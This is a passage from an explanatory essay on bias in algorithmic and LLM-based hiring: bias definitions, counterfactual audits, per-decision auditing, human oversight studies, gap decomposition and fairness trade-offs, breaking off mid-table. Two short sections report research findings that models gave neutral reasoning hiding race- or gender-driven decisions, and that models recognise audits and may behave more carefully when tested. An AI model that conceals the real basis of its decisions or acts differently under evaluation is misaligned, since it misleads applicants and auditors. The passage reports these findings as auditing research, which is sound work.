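Hiring raises the same difficulty. In the example of the six applicants, the planner and the firm use the same predictions of output. But society may care less about what an applicant would produce than about what the job would do for the applicant. Someone with three other offers loses little if the warehouse turns him down, while the man with the old theft conviction may have no other offers, and a job could change his life. A planner who cared about that would need to predict how much each applicant would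 gain from the job, and firms don't normally collect the data to do so. No choice of ψ_g can make up for the missing information, because people in the same group would gain very different amounts.

Disclosure would still help in such a case, even though it wouldn't make the parties agree. A regulator who knew that the target was length of stay could ask the firm to justify that choice.

### Kasy's objection

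If a regulator did inspect the firm that took the applicants at 100, 96 and 95, and tested it for bias, the firm would probably pass. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that this is a flaw in most definitions of bias, which measure how far a decision departs from maximising profit and so favour the firm's owners from the start.

Kasy illustrates the point with a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will contribute most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal. It predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to need to care for elderly relatives, so both may be less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not biased, because it maximises profits as intended.

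Cowgill and Tucker explain that the traditional economic test for bias, named after Becker, compares the least productive person hired from each group. If an employer dislikes hiring women, the weakest woman it hires should outperform the weakest man. In the example of the six applicants, the profit-maximising firm's weakest hires are at 96 in group A and 95 in group B, so there is no sign that it held group B to a higher standard. The planner's weakest hires are at 100 and 90, so by this test she discriminates against group A, whose applicant at 96 she rejected.

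Kasy extends the argument to definitions of fairness from computer science, many of which compare error rates. One requires the system to select the same share of the good workers in each group. If 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B were worth more than their wage, a firm that could identify good workers perfectly would hire exactly those 90 people. Its error rate would be zero in both groups, so it would satisfy nearly all the standard definitions, even though it would hire twice as many people from group A.

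Kasy proves that the differences in error rates shrink towards zero as profits approach their maximum. However, a firm can come fairly close to the maximum and still fail these tests. Suppose it wrongly rejects 4 of the 30 good workers in group B and none of the 60 in group A. If every good worker is equally profitable, it loses 4 of 90 units of profit, or about 4%. It has hired all the good workers in group A but only 87% of those in group B, a gap that an auditor would want to investigate. Tests for bias can therefore reveal something about real firms, which make many mistakes. Kasy accepts that bias may be one of the mechanisms that produce inequality, and therefore worth studying.

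Demographic parity escapes the objection because it requires equal selection rates, whatever the differences in productivity. The impact ratio compares the same rates, and the perfectly profitable firm has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold. But a firm that could prove it hired exactly the good workers would have an excellent justification for the disparity.

Kasy wants researchers to ask instead how automated decisions affect people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. Somebody has to choose the weights, which is a political decision that tests for bias don't seem to require. His argument also shows that auditing for bias, the usual method, may be the wrong way to find a hidden conflict. An audit can reveal that a firm is prejudiced or makes poor predictions, but it will find little if the firm is simply good at making money. The conflict then appears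 only when somebody calculates what a different choice would have cost and who would have benefited.

### What employees understand without being told

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that no written goal is ever complete, however well a firm states it. They compare the goals that designers give to machines with employment contracts and other agreements, which economists and lawyers have long known to have gaps. People cannot foresee every situation, writing rules for all the ones they do foresee costs too much, and a court could not verify some of the things they care about.

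Contracts work anyway because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for every box she carries across a room. One day there is a vase in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. In effect, society has added an implied term to her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

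The same can happen in hiring. Suppose a shop owner tells a manager to find people who will stay at least a year. The manager is unlikely to take this to mean he should reject everyone who looks after a sick parent, even if such people leave sooner on average. He knows that others would think it cruel, and he may think so himself. A system trained to predict length of stay does not take this into account. If the data contains anything that indicates caring responsibilities, and carers left sooner in the past, the system will give them lower scores.

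Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic research about jobs that are only partly measurable. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to recommend unnecessary ones, because honesty is harder to measure than repairs. Employers can therefore do better by rewarding the measurable part of a job less strongly. A shop that selects staff purely on predicted first-year sales runs a similar risk, since some of the top sellers may succeed by misleading customers. It may do better by giving sales less weight, even though sales are what it can predict best.

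The argument has limits when applied to hiring. Designers can add some of the missing terms, for example by excluding information about family circumstances, but only if they think of them. The norms that managers use to fill gaps can also be unfair. Before 1964, a manager who followed local custom might have turned away Black applicants without being told to. Because norms vary so much, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can work out what the people around them would condemn, rather than machines with one community's values built in. They describe this as a research programme, not something that already exists.

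### Whether the target reveals a conflict or creates one

If managers quietly soften their instructions, a conflict that appears when a firm automates may be partly new. Suppose that the manager in the six-applicant example used to choose people like those at 100, 95 and 90, perhaps because he felt that the applicant at 90 deserved a chance, or just because he liked her. The firm lost 6 units of output and never knew. It then buys a system with output as the target, which selects the applicants at 100, 96 and 95. The conflict between profit and equity existed all along, but the manager had been settling it in favour of group B, whereas the system's choices favour the firm. The applicant at 90 would have been hired before, so the written target harmed her rather than exposing an existing injustice against her.

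A different manager, who disliked group B, would have chosen the applicants at 100, 96 and 92. The same system would then give group B a place it did not have before. A third manager might already have been choosing the applicants at 100, 96 and 95. The system would then change nothing except that outsiders could examine the choice, and this is the only case in which automation reveals a conflict without also changing who is hired.

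Nobody can tell from the target alone which of these managers a firm used to have. Comparing the firm's hires before and after it automated would help, but separating the effect of automation from that of any other changes at the time would take further work. The evidence that employers contact fewer Black applicants than white applicants with equivalent résumés suggests that managers' discretion has not, on the whole, helped Black applicants. It may have helped other groups, such as carers.

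Motive still matters when the target is written down, but the question about it changes. A rejected applicant used to ask why the manager turned her down. Kleinberg and colleagues expect lawyers to ask instead why the firm chose this outcome to predict. A firm that counts hours at work may care about idle computers, or it may have chosen the measure because it favours men, and its executives can be as evasive about this as any manager. But the new question is easier to investigate, and there is more reason to do so because one choice applies to thousands of applicants. If the data exists, an investigator can also train a second system with a different target, such as the amount of data entered, and see how many women it would have selected. If many more women would have passed and the firm would have lost nothing, the firm would need to explain its choice.

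### "Find the best candidate"

All of this assumes a target. A system trained on a firm's own records must have one, but an employer can tell a language model to "find the best candidate" and get a ranking within seconds. This instruction is no more definite than the manager's search for good workers. As in the experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the model will fill the gaps with whatever notions it acquired in training. The employer did not choose those notions, and they may not match what the people around the firm would accept.

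Hiring assessments had vague targets before language models. In 2019, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* found that some vendors of customised assessments did not explicitly state what they were predicting. They scored applicants on various competencies and used a custom formula to combine the results into a "fit" score. Still, somebody had written the formula, and an investigator could in principle have asked to see it.

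The kind of audit that Rambachan and colleagues describe depends on a table of past workers and their outcomes, from which the regulator can learn which characteristics predict performance. An employer that only writes a prompt for a language model has no such table to provide. An investigator also cannot repeat the training on the firm's data to see whether the firm could have made much better predictions, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose for trained systems.

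The employer could write a more precise instruction, such as "rank these applicants by how likely they are to stay for a year". This would give outsiders a written target that they can dispute. But the model has no data from the shop's staff records, so its ranking may have little to do with who stays. To find out, the shop would have to save the ranking, wait a year and compare it with who stayed. Even then, it would not learn whether the applicants it turned away would have stayed.

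## Putting questions to a screening system

A tester can learn how a language model chooses between applicants by running counterfactual queries, which change details of an application to see whether the model's decision changes. This works even if the employer has given the model no definite target, and it also works on a system trained on the firm's own records.

### How a counterfactual query works

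Let f be the screening system, a the feature under test and x everything else in the application. The tester runs the application as it stands, changes a to a′ while leaving x alone, runs it again and records the difference:

f(x, a′) − f(x, a)

Suppose the system scores the warehouse applicant at 58 with his theft conviction and 66 without it. If the cut-off is 62, he misses the interview because of the conviction. Another applicant's score might also rise by 8 points, from 40 to 48, when the tester deletes his conviction, but he fails either way. The tester therefore needs to record both the score and the decision.

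To find out how the system treats convictions in general, the tester repeats the procedure on many applications and averages the differences. The next step is to rule out chance. For yes-or-no decisions, a standard method called McNemar's test looks only at the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. If the feature doesn't matter, these pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. When b pairs favour one version and c favour the other, the test statistic is

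(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone pushes this above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

In their audit of fourteen models, Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave different answers on 1,396 pairs. It approved only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 of them, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is far more than chance would produce (test statistic about 186) and amounts to a gap in approval rates of 2.12 percentage points.

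No manager could take part in such an experiment. Each model made 48,048 decisions about race alone, while Kline and colleagues could send at most about 1,000 applications to each company. A manager who saw the same résumé twice under different names would also become suspicious, and the first reading would influence the second. A model that starts fresh each time has no memory of the earlier version.

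The query also gives a result for a single person, which a correspondence study cannot. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the system can run it for any candidate.

Many language models generate text partly at random. Gao and colleagues switched this randomness off, but an employer may not have, and then a single pair of runs proves little. If the warehouse applicant passes 30 times out of 100 with the conviction and 70 times out of 100 without it, the conviction clearly matters, but nobody can say whether it decided the run that led to his rejection.

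The result gives the firm and its critics a definite number to argue about, but it does not show whether 8 points is too much to deduct for a theft committed fifteen years ago.

### What audits of language models have found

The first large audits found different biases. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) announced an audit of three models. According to HR Dive, the audit used about 550 real résumés and found that the models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of cases and names associated with women in 11%. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reported that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

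*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises a later, much larger test that An, Huang and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus*. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and added names that suggested a race and gender. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

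The gaps were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. But small differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced the roughly 35% of applicants who scored at least 80, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4.

These results also show how a test can miss discrimination by combining groups. If the four groups are the same size, Black applicants score on average only about 0.07 points below white applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

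Gao and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models, the latest released in April 2026. Nine of the thirteen models released after GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Black-sounding names, although two of these results were weak enough to have occurred by chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models they tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less prejudiced first overcorrected and then became more precise. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

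Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether such tests are too simple. They first used short prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and the gaps almost disappeared. They then kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

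When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps remained when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had thought might be responsible.

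The instructions interacted in ways that were hard to predict. When the researchers asked the leading commercial models to reason before answering, the racial gap vanished. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap came back. Even these tests were simpler than real hiring, since most prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Why the audits disagree

Some studies disagree even about the same model. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies of a single version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening while the other found none.

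One likely reason is that researchers ask for different kinds of answer. An and colleagues asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, varying only the applicants' names. The advantage in ratings reappeared at about half its earlier size. In hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier one.

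They also found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait they measured. *Fragile preferences* reports that list position generally had more influence than gender or name. If an audit always lists the white candidate first, a preference for the first résumé could therefore look like a preference for white applicants.

The 2024 audit from the University of Washington tested a different kind of system, whose models do not answer questions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models convert résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, so that a program can rank the résumés by how closely they match the job. There is little reason to expect a model that matches texts to have the same biases as a chatbot asked to act as a hiring manager.

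The amount of information about the applicant can also affect bias. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that biased outcomes in the 2024 audit rose by 22.2% when the researchers cut résumés to a name and job title. This may disadvantage people with little work history, including some who have been in prison.

Some apparent discrimination may be mere instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that systems for ranking applicants could be as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes in those traits. Models may also prefer particular names for no obvious reason. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names to avoid racial and ethnic cues. Such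 a preference could easily look like racism in an audit that used one name per group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reduces this risk by using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

Results from one country may not carry over to another. Roy and colleagues describe mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions, and detected no significant effect.

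Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results depend more on how researchers design the audit than on demographic bias. That is a good reason to distrust any general claim that language models favour one group. It matters less when testing one employer's system, because the employer has already chosen the model, the instructions and the answer format. The tester can copy these exactly, shuffle the order of the candidates and include some changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one white-sounding name with another.

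### Auditing each decision

Most audits report an average for a group, which is of little use to a rejected applicant or to a manager deciding which rejections to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running a counterfactual query on every decision that an applicant tracking system makes. (Employers use such systems to store, sort and often score applications.)

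The auditor first separates features that are qualifications, such as education, from those that are protected traits or their close proxies. The system then scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with all the protected features set to those of the advantaged group. The difference in points is the bias in that decision. If the applicant fails the first time and passes the second, the method marks the decision as harmful and estimates how much each protected feature contributed.

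Barach tested the method on two simple statistical models, not on a real hiring system. Barach trained each model on a different dataset, including the protected traits. One dataset, Adult, comes from the US census, and Barach treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to passing a screening. The other, COMPAS, concerns predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

In the census data, the protected traits changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that should have been passes, and in the rest the traits had helped the person pass. One rejected person scored 28.1, but would have scored 66.3 and passed with the protected features neutralised. The explanation attributed 9.83 of the lost points to being female, 7.16 to being over 40 and 4.52 to belonging to a racial minority. These add up to only 21.51 of the 38 points lost, because the explanation relies on a simplified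 version of the scoring model. The query's total is reliable here, but its breakdown is much less so.

Barach reports that the size of the change in score identifies altered decisions far better than group membership does. Reviewers who started with the largest changes would find half of the harmed people by examining 1% of decisions, compared with 32% if they reviewed people by group. This result is less impressive than it seems because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection turns into a pass in the second run, so anyone who has run both queries already has the complete list. The experiment shows that the method takes few resources and is easy to apply, but not that it finds independently established injustices.

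An earlier version of the method measured what share of the total influence on a score came from protected features, and it did worse than chance at identifying altered decisions. An applicant far below the cut-off can lose many points because of race without changing the outcome, while one just below it can lose an interview over a single point.

Barach also reversed every altered decision in the census data to see whether the groups would then have similar results. The impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for racial minorities, both still well below 0.8. Education and working hours also differed between the groups, and the method had classified these as legitimate qualifications and left them unchanged.

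### What changing a name leaves out

A test that changes only the name has the same limitation. The warehouse applicant's postcode, school or sports club may suggest his race just as clearly. If a tester replaces his Black-sounding name with a white-sounding one, the system may still treat him as Black, and the test will detect no difference in treatment.

Karvonen and Marks showed that such clues can matter. They removed direct signs of identity from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either for Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or for Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges.

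The colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways, so this alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks found further evidence inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. By comparing the average lists for text about Black and white people, the researchers found a direction, u, that roughly corresponds to race. They then changed each list, v, as follows:

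v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction for race, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose text about white people averages 6 and text about Black people averages 2. Then b is 4, and the edit sets every applicant's value to 4.

The researchers had found this direction using separate, artificial examples that mostly did not mention colleges, yet the edit greatly reduced the gap between the colleges. This suggests that the models had been treating the college as a sign of race. Across all their tests, the remaining gaps were below 2.5 percentage points. On a general knowledge test, the edit barely changed two of the four models' scores but lowered the other two by 1.1 and 3.7 points. The edit requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally lacks.

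Race may not be a separate feature that a tester can change. If the warehouse applicant had been white, he might have grown up in another district, attended another school and had different first jobs. Changing only his name leaves out most of what race has meant in his life, but if the tester also changed his schooling and work history, his qualifications would change too, and the test would no longer compare equally qualified people.

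Vecchione and colleagues note that researchers struggle to signal only the trait they want to study. A name chosen to signal one trait may also suggest social class or age. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes software that writes résumés differing in one demographic trait while keeping qualifications the same. This makes matched applications easy to produce, but somebody still has to decide what counts as changing only one trait.

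A criminal record is easier to isolate, because the tester can delete the line that mentions it. But if the applicant went to prison, deleting the conviction leaves an unexplained gap in his work history, which the system may also penalise. The tester could fill the gap with an invented job, but that would give him experience he doesn't have. A sensible approach would be to run both versions and report both results.

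### Reasons that leave out what mattered

An employer who asks a language model to explain its hiring decisions may not learn that they are discriminatory. Karvonen and Marks found no references to race or gender in models' reasoning, even when the decisions showed a clear bias. They searched the reasoning and also had another model check it.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode where it reasons at length before answering. In one scenario, it approved Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision, so race or gender had made the difference. The reasoning for these decisions never cited race or gender as a factor and gave neutral justifications instead.

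These explanations resemble those of the shoppers who chose stockings by their position and then cited quality as the reason. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more accurate when a model needs it to solve a hard problem. Résumé screening is different because something in the résumé can justify almost any decision. A rejected applicant may therefore learn less from such an explanation than from having the application run again.

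### Passing one test and failing the next

A result may also stop being true when the supplier updates its model. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points a year later, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap in 2026. Models from the same company can differ just as much. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model favoured Black-sounding names more strongly than any other model in the audit, while a larger Llama model released four months later had no clear racial gap. An employer that knows only that it used "a Llama model" has little idea which result applies. A rejected applicant needs a record of the exact model version and the instructions the employer gave it.

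Employers and suppliers could also choose tests that make a system look good. All the models that passed the simple test by Karvonen and Marks failed a more realistic one. Side-by-side comparisons can also be falsely reassuring. In the experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, models declared a tie whenever two applications were otherwise identical, whether they differed in race or in a hobby. Real applicants are never identical, so a tie reveals little about how the model would choose between two people with slightly different experience.

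Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models almost always recognised an obvious audit. A model has no memory of earlier trials, but it may have learned in training what a test for discrimination looks like. If it answers more carefully when it recognises one, the test will underestimate the bias in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this risk by using real applications and the employer's usual instructions, and by mixing the altered applications with ordinary ones.

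### When a person makes the final decision

All these tests examine the system's output, but a person often makes the final decision. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. If reviewers reliably corrected the system, its biases would matter less.

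Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment with 528 people recruited online. Participants saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to disguise the experiment's purpose. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and only one from the other.

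Participants first chose without help, and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves, basing the moderate bias on tests of real models. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
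| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Some followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations first shifted choices against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

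Professional recruiters probably follow biased advice less than the experiment suggests. Participants had little time and nothing at stake, and because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the recommendation did not require choosing a less qualified candidate.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) instead studied 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Those in human resources chose whom to hire from twelve pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done at adding up numbers. Some had no help, some had advice from a system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both traits. The researchers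 told participants which kind of system they had.

Participants were equally likely to follow either system, even though they knew one could lead them to discriminate. The fair system reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality, partly because participants overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

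This study touches on the conflict between profit and fairness. The discriminatory hiring system predicted performance with 91.3% accuracy and the fair one with 84.5%, but the researchers did not check these figures on separate data, so some of the difference may not be real. In follow-up interviews and workshops with only 13 people, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of fairness if the two conflicted. Still, a reviewer who works for the firm may not represent society's interests well, even if he notices the discrimination.

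Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between 2023 and 2025. For each vacancy, a system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could consult this list or search the database themselves before contacting suitable people.

Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If recruiters had contacted only the top candidates on the system's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 when they consulted the list and then searched.

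Recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing: when recruiters consulted the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, but the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters therefore corrected part of the imbalance, even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender in the search results. Nobody knows exactly how they did this. Unlike the participants in the experiments, they could also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for alternatives.

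A human reviewer can thus copy a system's bias, reduce it or add to it. Vecchione and colleagues warn that a manager who receives a fair list may move the discrimination to a later stage that is harder to examine. Good records would help locate it. Jobindex logged which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, so Kaya and Bogers could see where the balance between men and women changed. But nobody can rerun a log with a different applicant, so it would not show why a recruiter rejected the warehouse applicant after he had passed the screening.

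## Tracing a gap between groups to its cause

Suppose 50% of the men who apply for a sales job pass the firm's screening system, but only 30% of the women do. Counterfactual queries show that changing an applicant's sex doesn't change the score, so the gap must have another cause. The firm may have chosen a target that favours men, failed to collect information that would have helped women, or trained the system badly. The women may also have had less relevant experience, for reasons that arose long before they applied.

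Kleinberg and colleagues regard finding the cause of a gap between groups as the basic problem in regulating discrimination. They point out that Black people make up 15% of college-age Americans but only 6% of students at top private universities. These figures show serious barriers somewhere, but not whether the admissions committees created the gap or the applicants' schools did so years earlier. A court needs to know this to decide whose decisions to examine.

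### Four parts of a gap

For a trained system, Kleinberg and colleagues divide the gap exactly, using four quantities for each applicant:

- f is the applicant's true productivity.
- g is the target, such as first-year sales.
- h is an ideal prediction of the target from the inputs the firm collected.
- t is the score the trained system actually gives.

Let D stand for the difference between the two groups' averages, so that D(t) is the gap in scores. Then

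D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The equation is always true, because everything on the right cancels out except D(t). It is useful because it gives each cause its own term. The first term is the difference in true productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage. The others measure how much the target, the inputs and the training procedure each add to the gap or reduce it.

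An auditor can investigate these three choices if the firm has kept the right records:

| Choice | Test | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Retrain the system to predict a different outcome | All the outcomes the firm records, plus past performance reviews and promotions |
| Inputs | Add or remove information, and compare the inputs with those of similar firms | All the application data, including anything the system did not use |
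| Training | Train another system on the same data and see whether it predicts better | The training data, the procedure and the resulting scoring rule, plus data on all past applicants |

To measure the gap, the auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Her estimate of structural disadvantage is the gap that remains after the three tests.

Old records can also expose a false excuse. A firm might say it chose punctuality as its target because it values punctuality above everything else. That is hard to believe if its managers have ignored punctuality for years when deciding promotions.

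Inputs can cause a gap even if each looks harmless. An employer might record the rankings of four-year colleges but not those of two-year colleges, which Black students are relatively more likely to attend. Or it might record where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, so the system cannot identify strong students from poor schools.

The training data needs a separate check, because a second system trained on the same bad data would make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that deliberately hires its least productive minority applicants for a while, so that the data will count against other minority applicants. An auditor could detect this by comparing the people in the training data with everyone who applied.

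### Dividing a gap of 20 points

In the sales example, the gap in pass rates is 20 percentage points. The formula uses average scores, but pass rates are easier to compare because one target may be in dollars and another in months. Suppose the firm's target is first-year sales, and its application form asks only about full-time sales jobs.

In this invented case, an auditor retrains the system to predict sales over two years, keeping the number of people who pass the same, and the gap falls from 20 points to 12. She then adds part-time sales experience, which more of the women have, and the gap falls to 9. She also trains her own system on the same data and finds that it predicts no better than the firm's. The target therefore accounts for 8 points and the missing input for 3, leaving 9 that these changes do not explain.

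The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends on the order of the steps. Experience matters most in the first year, when newcomers are still learning the job, so if the auditor adds part-time experience before changing the target, the gap might fall by 6 points, to 14. Changing the target would then reduce it to 9. In this order, the target accounts for 5 points instead of 8, and the missing input for 6 instead of 3. The formula puts the target first, but a firm that wanted to play down its choice of target could use the other order. The two changes together remove 11 points in either order, so that total is more reliable than either share.

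The auditor can also estimate what the changes would cost. If the two-year target barely affected total sales, there would be no real conflict between the firm's profits and fairness to women. If it reduced sales by a tenth, somebody would have to decide how much profit the firm should give up for the sake of fairness.

The auditor's changes did not remove the remaining 9 points, but a different target or input might have, so she cannot conclude that society caused them. Nobody can calculate D(f) directly, because no firm has a record of true productivity.

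Some of the real difference in productivity may also be the firm's fault. If male colleagues harass the firm's saleswomen, the women may sell less, and the system will predict lower sales for female applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues note that such a system can predict how women will do in the existing workplace but not how they would do in a better one. An auditor could easily mistake this part of the gap for a disadvantage that women had before they applied.

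### When a system may need to know race or sex

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that withholding race and sex from a system to make it fair can make biased data more harmful. They imagine a firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The ratings contain useful information about the men, but the managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. Without data on sex, the system has to treat a low rating the same way for everybody, so it underestimates women's future sales. With that data, it can detect that the ratings predict only men's sales and ignore them for women.

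They also tested the idea on survey data about 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. They simulated a college that admitted half of these students, using predictions of their college grades and separate ranked lists for the two groups. They then compared three systems at the point where 14% of the admitted students would go on to get weak grades:

| System | Black share of admitted students |
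|---|---|
| Did not use race | 7% |
| Adjusted school results so that both groups had the same averages | 11% |
| Used race in its predictions | 19% |

The system that did not use race wrongly ranked some strong Black students as weak, because school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students.

The argument therefore conflicts with the ban on disparate treatment, even if the purpose of using race is to correct somebody else's prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with this use of race, and thought the courts' discomfort might well be a mistake. An employer can avoid part of the problem by using sex or race only to test the system. If the test shows that the ratings are misleading for women, the employer can drop the ratings for everyone, although it then loses useful information about the men.

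Knowing an applicant's group can help disadvantaged applicants, but it also makes statistical discrimination easier. A firm could, for instance, penalize every applicant from a group whose members leave their jobs sooner on average.

It also doesn't solve the problem if the system is trained to predict the biased ratings, because it will then correctly predict low ratings for women. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model was trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes, with race and ethnicity among the inputs. The model still underestimated the true risk of diabetes, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because these groups had less access to doctors.

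The researchers could detect and correct this error because the survey they used included blood tests. Sales figures might serve the same purpose for a sales job, but many firms have nothing to check their managers' ratings against.

### Why equal accuracy can mean unequal errors

Even if an auditor could explain the whole gap, people could still disagree about whether the system was fair. ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that people with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white.

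Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When these base rates differ, a system whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates. The reason is a formula that applies equally to hiring:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

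If a "positive" is an applicant whom the system selects, the terms mean the following:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the system selects anyway.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who would do the job well.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the system selects.

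Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected | 400 | 240 |
| Suitable, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuitable, selected | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 400 | 640 |

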